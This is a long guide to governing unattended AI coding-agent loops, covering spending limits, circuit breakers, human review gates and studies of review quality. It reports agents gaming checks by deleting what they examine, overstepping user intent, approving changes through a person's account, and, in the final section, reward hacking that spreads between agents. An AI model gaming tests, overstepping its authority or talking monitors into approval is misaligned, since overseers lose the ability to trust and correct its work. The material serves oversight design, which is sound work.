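At the firm, the breaker stops a loop after three consecutive runs that leave the same test failing. A stuck loop costs $2 every five minutes, so it has spent $6 by then. The daily limit would take almost six hours to stop it. The scheduler counts the failed runs because the loop once lost its own count, through the set-up mistake that allowed 864 attempts.

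The breaker also trips when the code returns to an earlier state. After each change, the scheduler stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the affected files and compares it with the previous ones. When the test-repair loop restored the old library, the dependency list would have matched the previous day's version, and the scheduler would have paused both loops. Engineers sometimes revert changes on purpose, so this rule will occasionally stop a loop that is working properly.

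The agent's own report shouldn't count as progress, and a verifier's approval can be misleading too. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe checks that pass when what they should examine is missing, so an agent could pass one by deleting what it examines. They found 47 flawed checks in their own catalogue of loops, in code that had already passed review.

Circuit breakers for agents still exist mostly as advice. Podala Narasimha recommends them to guard against runaway actions. A freeCodeCamp tutorial supplies working code that halts a loop after five turns or 15,000 tokens and hands it to a person. The code checks the limit before each call, as it should, but counts only tokens already used, so the last call can still exceed the limit.

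### What the vendors' controls block

Claude, Codex, Copilot and Cursor all offer limits that block usage, but some of these limits have to be switched on. GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing* and Cursor's *Spend limits* describe the controls for Copilot and Cursor.

| Product | Can block | Only reports | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's gateway for Claude | Daily, weekly and monthly caps for each developer | Warnings at 75 and 95 percent | A group cap gives every member the full amount |
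| Codex under OpenAI's Enterprise plan | Monthly limits for each user, and a cap for the whole workspace | Usage alerts | There is no workspace cap until someone sets one |
| OpenAI's API | Monthly limits for a project or organisation | Spend alerts | Entering an amount doesn't enforce it; the hard limit is a separate switch |
| GitHub Copilot | Each user's budget; wider budgets if "Stop usage" is on | Wider budgets if it is off | "Stop usage" is off by default |
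| Cursor | Team limits, and member limits on Enterprise plans | Alerts and billing groups | On older team plans, any member may be able to change the team's limit |

A company's overall Copilot budget needs particular care because it doesn't cap the whole bill. All Copilot plans have charged by usage since June 1, according to GitHub (2026), and each licence adds credits to a shared pool. The budget applies only after that pool is empty. In GitHub's example, a company with 400 licences and a $5,000 budget can owe $12,600, because it also pays $7,600 for the licences.

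The products also differ in which limit they apply when someone belongs to several groups. Anthropic's gateway applies the strictest group cap by default, while OpenAI applies the most generous. A company that copied its group limits from Anthropic's gateway to OpenAI could loosen them by accident.

Per-user limits don't apply to some agents. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise consumption guide* notes that when Claude works in a Slack channel, the organisation pays and per-user limits don't apply, so this work needs its own limit. Scheduled tasks in Anthropic's Cowork also keep spending whether or not anyone is watching, according to the company's *Managing spend*.

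The closest match for a shared pool of loops is a spending limit on an OpenAI project or on a workspace in Anthropic's developer console, since either covers total spending. The firm puts the API keys for all its loops in one workspace with a $6,250 limit, in case its scheduler fails.

Companies should recheck these settings from time to time. *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, an older thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes documentation describing project budgets that sent alerts but never stopped requests. OpenAI projects can now have hard limits, but an administrator who set a budget back then may not know that enforcing it takes another step.

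### Stopping a loop cleanly

A loop that stops abruptly can leave a half-finished change and no record of what it was doing. Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve part of the budget so that a stopped agent can still write a handover note. The firm does this by giving the agent $3.50 of each run's $4 and keeping $0.50 for the note and any call that overshoots the $3.50.

With Anthropic's task budgets, a model nearing its budget finishes its current work, summarises it and pauses, according to baeseokjae's *Claude Code task budgets guide 2026*. These budgets are advisory, so organisations still need a hard limit.

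When the test-repair loop reaches a limit, the scheduler follows four steps:

1. It refuses new model calls but lets a command that is already running finish, within the run's time limit. It also stops any other agents that the run started, because Claude Code's agent teammates keep using tokens until they exit.
2. It saves the handover note, the test results and the count of attempts outside the agent's working copy.
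3. It leaves unfinished edits on a separate branch and opens no pull request. Nothing reaches the shared code unless the whole repair has passed the verifier.
4. It marks the loop as paused in the registry and messages the owner and deputy with the limit reached, the amount spent and a link to the note.

Pausing the loop in the registry stops the scheduler from restarting it five minutes later, but the loop's own code may still retry refused calls. Anthropic's gateway and OpenAI's API refuse over-limit calls with error 429. Web services also use this error for temporary overload, so many programs wait and retry when they receive it. Anthropic's gateway adds an instruction not to retry, and OpenAI gives the reason in a separate error code. The firm's loops check for these signals and exit.

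A paused loop can also restart when a new budget period begins, because Anthropic's daily caps reset at midnight UTC and Cursor's limits reset at the start of each period. The firm's rule that a person must end a pause applies here too.

### When stopping does more harm

OpenAI warns that hard limits can interrupt production traffic. A coding loop is rarely that critical, but suppose a change to the firm's payment code breaks 60 tests the night before a release. The test-repair loop is fixing them when it reaches its $140 limit at 3 a.m. The loop is working properly, and a late release would cost far more than another $100 of model use.

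Rerouting the loop to another model would avoid the interruption. LiteLLM's *Budget fallbacks* describes a gateway that reroutes calls without returning an error to the calling program. The firm, however, prefers to pay for more use of the model it has tested.

In this situation, the on-call engineer can release their $150 after reading the handover note. That buys about 75 more runs at $2 each. Snowflake documents a similar arrangement, in which an administrator restores access for selected users after the budget runs out and a second cut-off applies at 200 percent.

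Approving emergency money should not reset the circuit breaker. If the loop has failed three times on the same test, it will probably keep failing with another $150, so the engineer has to repair that test by hand or exclude it before restarting the loop. The increase also has to end soon. OpenAI's temporary increases last until the end of the usage period, which could be almost a month away, so the firm's scheduler withdraws whatever is left of the $150 at nine the next morning.

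When spending controls fail, a company may have to choose between interrupting work and risking overspending. If Anthropic's gateway can't reach its database within two seconds, it lets requests through by default, though a company can set it to refuse them. The default suits engineers, who would otherwise lose their tools during an outage. The firm uses the stricter rule for loops. If the scheduler can't read the budget, it starts no new runs, but the on-call engineer can start an urgent one by hand.

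## Requiring human review for unattended loops

The invented firm requires people to review the work of unattended loops. "Unattended" means only that no one watches a run between its trigger and its exit. People can still review the loop's design before it starts, each change before it merges, each consequential action before it happens, and a sample of the finished work afterwards.

The payments company Stripe combines unattended agents with human review. Stripe's *Minions* describes in-house agents that typically start work from a Slack message and finish with a pull request, with no interaction in between. Its second part reports that more than 1,300 of these pull requests merge each week. They contain no human-written code, and people review them all. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that the total does not show how thorough the reviews are or whether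 they ever change the outcome.

### Four things to review

| What a person reviews | Risk it suits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's design, before it starts | Faults that every run would repeat, such as excessive permissions or a weak verifier | Mistakes specific to one run |
| Each change, before it merges | Faulty code that does no harm until it runs | Damage the agent does while working |
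| Each consequential action, before it happens | Harm that nobody can undo, such as deleted data | Harm that builds up from many small permitted actions |
| A sample of finished work | Frequent, minor mistakes and gradual declines in quality | Most individual mistakes |

Reviewing a loop's design takes the least time per run. The firm's test-repair loop runs up to 288 times a day, so an hour spent on its design affects thousands of runs. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to reorganising software development around agents, recommends a similar review for single tasks. The agent writes a plan that names the files it will change, the order of work and the tests that will check the result. It can't edit anything until an engineer accepts the plan, and riskier plans go to a technical lead or architect. For a loop, the reviewer reads the standing instructions, permissions, verifier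 and stop condition.

Approving actions individually slows a loop down because it has to wait each time. Stripe avoids most of these approvals by running its agents on isolated development machines, with no access to real user data, production services or unrestricted internet. Isolation is the better choice where it's possible, but some loops are meant to change something outside the sandbox. Platform Engineering, in an article that promotes a report written with the software vendor Coder, recommends explicit approval for production deployments, infrastructure changes and access to sensitive data.

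Reviewing a sample of finished work can reveal recurring problems, though it comes too late to prevent the ones it finds. GitHub advises companies to read some session transcripts from repositories that hold secrets, infrastructure code or automated workflows. Reviewers look for agents that change files outside their task, retry failed commands endlessly or ignore instructions. If 5 percent of a loop's changes are faulty, a random sample of ten has about a 40 percent chance of including at least one faulty change (1 − 0.95^10). Sampling ten changes a month would probably reveal a persistent problem within a few months, but would miss most isolated ones.

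### Who may approve a change

At Stripe, the engineer who started the agent checks the result first, then opens the pull request and asks another engineer to review it. GitHub similarly treats whoever triggered an agent as the first reviewer and co-author of its work, and says the person who approves the pull request shares responsibility for the result. Nobody triggers a scheduled loop, so at the firm the loop's owner checks the result first.

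The owner shouldn't be the only approver. The owner wrote the instructions and chose the verifier, and could easily repeat any mistaken assumption behind those choices during the review. Owners may also want their loops to build a good record and be promoted to a higher tier.

Review by a second agent is no substitute for review by another person, although many companies seem to rely on it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publication for software managers. About 47 percent said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote, and only 14 percent had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. In Anthropic's playbook, an AI reviewer ranks problems by severity but cannot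 approve or block a change on its own. A person responsible for that part of the code has to approve it.

Pull requests from unattended loops need human review because no developer understands the change until somebody reads it. Some engineers think even one human reviewer is often unnecessary. Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, argues that the developer who submits a change should understand and test it, with agents helping to find bugs, and that colleagues shouldn't then have to check whether the developer did so. This is reasonable for engineers who use agents as tools, but it depends on a developer who understands the change.

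According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Code team aims for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or the number of changes it has to reverse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes the result as layers of automated checks and AI reviews, with human approval based on risk. A company needs good records of incidents and reversals to copy this approach. The firm has only just begun to keep them, so it requires human approval for everything except changes to user documentation.

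### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's retail site, the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays the report, which attributes the plan to an email from senior vice president Dave Treadwell.

Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that none of the outages involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that outage, an engineer had followed bad advice that a tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

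Internal documents point to a different measure. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the retail site. NDTV, relaying Business Insider, describes a temporary 90-day programme covering about 335 critical systems. Amazon's denial could be accurate even if this programme existed, because a rule that slows every change to a critical system doesn't single out engineers who use AI. The public evidence doesn't show whether the reported sign-off rule ever took effect, so it isn't an established precedent for other companies.

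According to The Stack, AWS introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" after a separate outage. Amazon denied that an AI agent had caused the outage. AWS didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents, so software can't enforce it as stated.

Even if the reported sign-off rule was real, seniority is a weak test of who should review a change. A mid-level engineer who maintains the payment system will probably notice more in a change to it than a senior engineer who has never worked on it. The firm therefore chooses reviewers by the code a change affects.

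### Changes that always need a specialist

| Area | Who approves | A fault that ordinary tests can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Login and user permissions | Security engineer | One type of user can skip a check |
| Payments | Payments engineer | A retry charges the customer twice |
| Secrets | Security engineer | An access key appears in a log |
| Infrastructure and workflow files | Platform engineer | A service gains more access than it needs |
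| Data deletion | Engineer responsible for the data | A query matches more records than intended |
| Agent instructions and tool settings | Platform lead | A loop gains a way around its own checks |

GitHub recommends human review for the last group because one altered instruction can affect many later sessions. Many of these instructions are in Markdown, a text format that engineers also use for documentation. If the firm exempted all Markdown files from review as documentation, a loop could rewrite its own instructions without anyone checking.

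A list of folders will also miss some risky changes. A rounding function might sit in an unlisted shared folder, but changing it could alter every invoice. The firm therefore requires specialist approval for changes to the sensitive areas and to any code they call directly.

### Three levels of oversight for regulated software

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes a more formal way for banks and other regulated companies to match review to risk. At the strictest of three levels (for example, a loan approval threshold), a person approves the agent's approach before it writes any code and authorises deployment afterwards. At the middle level (for example, a mobile banking screen), the agent writes and tests the code, and a person approves deployment. At the lightest level (for example, an extra field in an internal log), software deploys the change automatically and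 monitors the result.

Four properties determine the level: whether a regulator considers the function strategic, how close the code is to customers, whether anyone can reverse the change, and how sensitive the data is. Kang's algorithm applies these rules in order and stops at the first match:

1. Code for a strategic function gets the strictest level.
2. Code that customers use directly gets the middle level.
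3. Code that supports customer systems indirectly gets the middle level if it involves personal data or an irreversible change.
4. Code with an uncertain classification gets the strictest level.
5. Code with a dependency link to a strategic function gets the strictest level if the link is direct, and the middle level otherwise.
6. All other code gets the lightest level.

Kang says that increasing a risk can never reduce oversight, but the order of the rules means that it can. Internal code with a direct link to a credit decision gets the strictest level under rule 5. If customers also used that code directly, rule 2 would apply first and assign it only the middle level. An internal tool that permanently deletes personal data could get the lightest level, because rule 3 covers only code that supports customer systems. A company adopting the scheme should check every rule, apply the strictest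 result, and add a rule for irreversible internal changes.

No organisation has tested the scheme in production. Kang compared it with the Bank of Thailand's published requirements and concluded that it addresses all 17 that apply, but neither regulators nor outside experts have confirmed this. Kang also estimates that the scheme would preserve 84 to 97 percent of the speed of coding without oversight. The central estimate is a weighted average of assumed speeds at the three levels:

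(0.70 × 98%) + (0.20 × 85%) + (0.10 × 55%) = 91.1%

Kang also assumes the proportions of work at each level, so the result is only as reliable as those guesses. Kang would also relax oversight on thin evidence, letting work move to a lighter level after as few as 20 consecutive clean deployments, provided that compliance staff agree and reviewers have rejected less than 5 percent of changes. By the calculation the firm uses for promoting loops, 20 clean deployments are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14 percent.

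### Evidence that comes with the change

Reviewers need evidence they can check quickly. Grebenyuk (2026), in *Bring Receipts*, asks agents for proof that a person can verify in about a minute without building the software. The agent first reproduces the fault in a version without the fix, and stops if it can't. It then provides screenshots from before and after the change, tests that fail without the fix, and checks of other areas the change could affect. This is one developer's practice for phone apps, but most of it applies to other software.

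The evidence should come from the tools that ran the tests, not from the agent's summary. For bug fixes, Anthropic's playbook has the agent write a test that reproduces the fault, confirm that it fails for the expected reason and save it before starting the repair. A script then prevents the agent from editing the test. The firm's test-repair loop starts with a failing test, so the fault is already reproduced, but the loop must still provide evidence that the repair addresses the cause and that the full test suite passes.

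### Enforcing review with branch rules

GitHub lets companies enforce most of these requirements. A CODEOWNERS file assigns parts of the code to people or teams. Rules on the main branch, which holds the shared code, then block a merge until the right people approve it. GitHub advises companies to require independent review and to apply the same checks to agents' changes as to everyone else's.

The firm also has GitHub discard an approval whenever new code arrives. Otherwise, a loop could get approval for a harmless change and then add something else before the merge. No loop can edit CODEOWNERS without the platform lead's approval, and no account can bypass the branch rules.

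GitHub stops people from approving their own pull requests, but it records a loop's service account as the author of the loop's pull requests, so the loop's owner could approve them alone. The firm prevents this with an automated check that looks up the owner and deputy in the loop registry and blocks the merge until someone else has approved.

### Approving one exact action

Branch rules don't cover actions that bypass pull requests. One of the firm's loops, for example, deletes test databases that nobody has used for 30 days. Podala Narasimha proposes that a gateway hold such actions for human approval. The reviewer would see who requested the action, why, its exact details and a preview of its effect. The approval would expire and apply only to a hash of the tool and its settings, so permission to delete one database couldn't be used to delete another.

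The firm also limits each approval to one use, because a faulty loop could otherwise repeat the same action until the approval expired. Just before acting, the gateway repeats the preview and blocks the action if the result has changed, for example because someone has started using the database again.

Claude Code's hooks run before an agent acts and can allow the action, block it or ask a person. Administrators can install hooks that engineers cannot switch off, but a hook only helps if it checks for the right thing. A sample script in Anthropic's playbook, meant only as an illustration, blocks commands containing both "deploy" and "production" unless someone has set an approval variable. The script accepts any value for that variable, so one approval could cover several releases, and a release command that used different words would pass unchecked.

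### When nobody answers

A request must count as refused if no reviewer responds, because a gate that approves requests after a delay lets changes through unreviewed when everyone is busy. This rule could leave an urgent security fix waiting all weekend, so the firm has the on-call engineer find a qualified reviewer for urgent changes. The on-call engineer can't waive the review, but can restore the previous version by hand if an earlier change is causing harm and no reviewer is available.

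Requests shouldn't stay open indefinitely. After several days, other changes may have altered the code around a proposed repair, so the evidence may no longer show what would happen after a merge. The firm closes old requests and has the loop start again from the current code.

### Testing a gate by refusing something

Jarmak argues that an approval step that can't change what happens next only records that someone agreed. For a review to work, the reviewer must be able to stop or alter the action, see the relevant evidence, decide without a forced default or an impossible workload, and be prepared to look for the relevant risk. An engineer named as the approver without these conditions would mostly serve to take the blame.

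Jarmak's own approval queue failed this test because missing components let scripts proceed without waiting for a person. In another of Jarmak's projects, a check stopped blocking changes when a program it depended on was missing. Jarmak acknowledges that the evidence on human gates is thin and that the four conditions come from a framework that hasn't been empirically validated. But the basic test of refusing an action and seeing whether it happens anyway doesn't depend on that framework.

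The firm tests its gates on a copy of the repository and on disposable databases.

| Test | Result that passes |
|---|---|
| Refuse a change, then try to merge it through the website, from the command line and with the loop's own account | The main branch stays the same |
| Approve a change, then add another edit | GitHub asks for a new approval |
| Have only the loop's owner approve | The merge remains blocked |
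| Approve the deletion of one database, then request another with the same approval | The gateway refuses |
| Ignore a request until it expires | Nothing happens |
| Switch off the approval service | The gateway refuses every action that needs approval |

Passing these tests shows that a refusal takes effect, but not that reviewers notice when they should refuse.

### The firm's review rule

Review by a second engineer is documented practice at Stripe. The specialist areas combine recommendations from vendors and practitioners, while single-action approvals and refusal tests are proposals from individual authors. The time limits and sample sizes are invented. The full rule for unattended loops is:

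1. Before a loop starts, the platform lead and an engineer other than its owner or deputy approve its instructions, permissions, verifier and stop condition. If the platform lead owns the loop, the head of engineering takes the lead's place. They review the design again whenever any of these changes.
2. An engineer other than the owner or deputy approves each change before it merges. This person must have worked on that part of the code within the past year. Approval by an AI reviewer doesn't count.
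3. Changes that affect only user documentation may merge without approval. Agent instructions don't count as documentation.
4. A specialist approves any change to login, payments, secrets, infrastructure, data deletion or agent settings, and any change to code that these areas call directly. A specialist who meets the conditions in clause 2 can give both approvals.
5. Each change includes the loop and run identifiers, proof of the original problem, test results from the build system, a list of anything left untested, and instructions for undoing the change. Reviewers return incomplete requests without reading the code.
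6. A named person other than the owner or deputy approves each production release, deletion of data, change to live infrastructure or message to customers. Each approval covers one exact action, works once and expires after 30 minutes.
7. Silence means refusal. If a change waits for one working day, the scheduler alerts the platform lead. After three working days, the scheduler closes the request and pauses the loop. Requests for individual actions lapse after 30 minutes.
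8. In an emergency, the on-call engineer finds a qualified reviewer or restores the previous version by hand. The on-call engineer can't waive a required approval.
9. Each month, an engineer who didn't approve the work reads ten randomly chosen results from each loop, including documentation changes that merged without approval.
10. The platform team tests every gate each quarter and after any change to the branch rules or gateway. If a test fails, the team pauses every loop that depends on that gate until it works.

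## How well human review works at agent volume

In the most direct test so far of whether people notice agents' errors, people reviewed single commands and missed most of the dangerous ones. Studies of whole pull requests mostly record reviewers' actions, such as approving or commenting, and seldom count the errors they let through.

### Approving one action at a time

Claude Code users who review actions by hand approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show how well people review them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused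 it. The classifier that screens actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who got through 50 requests may also have approved commands more quickly from the start. The testers had less at stake than engineers working on their own code, and Anthropic used the result to justify making auto mode the default. Even so, a 13.6 percent refusal rate is low enough that a company shouldn't count on step-by-step approval to catch a dangerous command.

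Claude Code users respond differently to larger decisions, rejecting 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections reflect taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people engage more with occasional decisions about direction than with frequent small ones. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point avoided small decisions by bypassing permissions or telling Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command.

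Experienced users approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic's usage study, republished in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that people with around ten sessions interrupt Claude in 5 percent of turns, compared with around 9 percent for more experienced users. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and this share rises with experience. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be a sensible way to supervise a session, but nobody is there to interrupt an unattended loop.

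### What reviewers do with agents' pull requests

Reviewers seem to become more lenient towards agents with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in open-source projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenths of their reviews. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because queues were longer.

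Better agents could also explain this pattern, and Yu and colleagues couldn't rule that out because they had no measure of code quality. They favour habituation partly because approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period. They also found that the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to comment less, although better code would need fewer comments too. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that the effect of experience persists after accounting for the date and size of the change, but size is a poor measure of quality.

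Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to the 14 percent typical of human-written pull requests. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since more changes can get a review while each review becomes less demanding.

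The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agent-written pull requests have a higher rate of independent review than human-written ones, and otherwise they have a lower rate. The firm's rule does not count a loop's owner as a reviewer, so the firm would treat those pull requests as unreviewed.

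Sometimes it isn't clear whether a person made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines 786 merged pull requests at Bashi AI, a London fintech startup where Manji is the technical lead and agents work through people's GitHub accounts. Once the company enforced its branch rules continuously, all 263 merges into the main branch (excluding those by a dependency bot) had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Some of these approvals relayed Manji's decision and others were left to the agent, but no record shows which. Manji recommends giving agents separate identities and listing only people in the CODEOWNERS file, so that an agent can comment but its approval doesn't count.

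One of Bashi AI's other two engineers said they read much of each change but not every line before approving it, and have agents run the tests and draft the review. Both engineers said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. In one case, a test that had passed in the build system failed in three of five runs on the engineer's machine. Reading the change alone added little. Two engineers are a tiny sample, but their advice takes little effort to follow, so the firm asks each reviewer to run at least one check that the loop did not.

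### What acceptance and later fixes reveal

Acceptance rates are weak evidence of whether reviewers catch errors. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) cites a study in which maintainers merged 83.8 percent of agent-assisted pull requests, more than half of them without further changes. *VeeReview* (2026) cites another in which maintainers rejected 46.41 percent of agent-proposed fixes. The samples differ, and neither rate shows whether the decisions were right. In a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, cited in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a merge was a poor guide to later code quality.

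Later repairs are a better measure. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) compared merged agent pull requests that needed a follow-up fix with those that did not. Review time and comment counts were only very slightly lower for those that needed a fix. The number of commits before the merge was a stronger predictor. Within the same repository, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix afterwards. Reviewers should therefore be more suspicious of a change that passes after many rounds of rework.

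Telling reviewers that an agent wrote the code may not make them more thorough. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as each reviewed four pull requests. People had written all the code, but the researchers attached AI labels to parts of it. Participants looked at labelled code for up to 60 percent longer when it was complex. Shorter eye movements indicate closer reading, but theirs were no shorter. The experiment did not measure how many faults they found. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an earlier trial with 28 participants, in which disclosure improved some checking and performance.

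The person at the end of a session may also have more left to check than they realise. A person was present at the end of every coding episode that Khan and K S studied, yet about a quarter of the episodes that changed code ended with no recorded check. When the agent did check its work, it usually ran the changed program or opened it in a browser. Formal tests made up only 4.5 percent of its checks. Developers may have tested some of the unverified changes by hand afterwards, which the logs would not show, but they had to notice that a check was missing.

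### When review needs more hours than people have

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites telemetry from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91 percent in teams with high AI adoption. Bhati cites a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers in which autonomous agents increased commits by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Review is one of several stages that could explain the gap.

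According to Kang, researchers at Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, found that integration problems and the high cost of human feedback significantly limited the value of the company's own agents. Kang also argues that reviewing everything at the traditional speed would use up the entire productivity gain, but gives no measurement from Atlassian to support this.

Suppose the invented firm's 12 loops together open 60 pull requests a day that need approval. Each takes 20 minutes to review, and eight reviewers can each spare 90 minutes:

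- Work arriving: 60 × 20 minutes = 20 hours
- Time available: 8 × 90 minutes = 12 hours, enough for 36 reviews
- Growth in the backlog: 60 − 36 = 24 pull requests a day

After five working days, 120 pull requests are waiting, which is more than three days' work. The firm's rule closes a request after three working days and pauses its loop, so the first loops pause in the second week.

Alternatively, the reviewers could clear the whole queue by spending 12 minutes on each change instead of 20. The team would then look more efficient in the records, even if it was only reviewing less carefully.

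The calculation leaves out the time the loops' owners spend checking each result first. Bhati notes that authors at Google spend about 60 minutes actively working on a change between sending it for review and submitting it. At $100 an hour, 20 hours of review a day costs about $42,000 over 21 working days, nearly seven times the firm's $6,250 monthly cap on its loops' model use.

| Remedy | What it does to the sum | Drawback |
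|---|---|---|
| Fewer runs | Balances it if the loops open only 36 pull requests | The test-repair loop acts only on failures, so halving its runs may save few reviews |
| Smaller changes | Balance it if each review takes 12 minutes | Splitting every change in two makes 120 pull requests and leaves six minutes for each |
| A cap on open pull requests | Stops the backlog growing | Adds no review time, and urgent work may wait behind trivial work |
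| Sampling | Balances it if 24 changes a day merge unread | If 5 percent are faulty, about six faulty changes merge unread each week |
| Stronger tests | Leave 16 hours of work if they reject 12 changes | Someone has to write the tests, and a loop may resubmit what they reject |
| More reviewers | 14 people supply 21 hours | Reviewers must know the code, and they lose time for their own work |

The evidence is best for stronger tests. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of real software problems for testing agents. Shen and colleagues report that when researchers strengthened its tests, the new ones rejected almost 19 percent of the patches that had passed the old ones. The table's figure of 12 in 60 assumes that the firm's tests have similar gaps. In support of smaller changes, *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites work showing that larger pull requests are less likely to merge,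 whichever agent wrote them. But they may merge less often because they involve harder tasks, so splitting them won't necessarily help.

The firm combines several remedies. Stronger tests reject 12 changes before anyone reads them, and daily quotas limit the loops to 36 pull requests in total. A loop doesn't start work beyond its quota, which also saves model costs. The firm then adds two reviewers, which gives it 15 hours of review time for 12 hours of work. It needs the spare time because some changes require a second approval from a specialist and a team with no slack never catches up after a bad day. It also extends the test-repair loop's limit of five waiting pull requests to every loop. Osmani also recommends limits on work in progress, but as a practitioner's advice, without measurements to support it.

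The firm doesn't replace approval with sampling, because merging 24 unread changes a day would abandon its review rule for 40 percent of the work.

### AI reviewers as a first filter

An AI reviewer costs little and doesn't get tired, but it misses many subtle errors. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review the same 90 agent-written patches for Django, a web framework, at three levels of effort. Of these patches, 55 were wrong, and they were deliberately difficult to catch because all had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests. Even the best setting, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 45 percent of the wrong patches, and the worst accepted 78 percent.

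When the AI reviewers rejected a wrong patch, they usually named the actual defect. Across all nine settings, they accepted 290 of 495 wrong submissions (59 percent) and rejected 27 of 315 correct ones (9 percent). Suppose six of the firm's 60 daily pull requests are wrong in this way. At those average rates, an AI reviewer would send back two or three wrong changes and four or five correct ones. People would still have 53 to read, which would take almost 18 hours, and three or four of those would be wrong. At the study's average cost for Opus, all 60 reviews would cost about $5 a day, so the filter is worth having, but it can't replace the human reviewers.

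The study covers only one framework, so its exact rates may not carry over to other code. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may have checked something the original problem description didn't require. Two of the study's three authors work at Trust My Bot, whose software requires every push to pass an AI review.

A second model adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two reviewers each miss 45 percent of errors, both will miss about 20 percent if their misses are independent, but 45 percent if they have identical blind spots. Bhati asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. Shen and colleagues didn't measure how much the errors of author and reviewer models overlap, but they found that Opus was more likely to accept a wrong patch when it seemed to remember the official fix from its training. An author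 model with similar training data could share that weakness. Similarly, Manji points out that people who check only an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed.

Reviewers probably do better when they can't see the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's commentary or the output of its tools. Anthropic designed it this way so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into approving an action. Adding the omitted text also made the classifier worse at detecting actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

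Even so, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. An instruction to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic uses auto mode by default for its own Claude Code work, and companies such as Adobe and Nuro run it in production. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

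The firm gives its AI reviewer the task, the code and the test results, but not the agent's summary. The reviewer can return a change to the loop once, with reasons. If the loop resubmits the change, the request goes to a person, so a false alarm can't block good work indefinitely. A person still decides whether the change is what the firm wanted, whether anyone authorised it, and whether the firm can accept the risk of harm that nobody could undo.

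### Cheating that spreads after a rejection

Rejecting a bad change protects the shared code, but other agents may still learn from that change. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents and programming problems with one faulty test. A correct program would fail that test, and the instructions prohibited agents from working around it. Agents could report the fault or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

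Only 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read one another's earlier submissions and see from labels whether the system had accepted them. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat from a teammate, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agents could still read the code, which was nearly always labelled as rejected, and 59 of these 172 agents cheated anyway. The rejected code may have shown them a method that worked, since every honest solution failed the faulty test. Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

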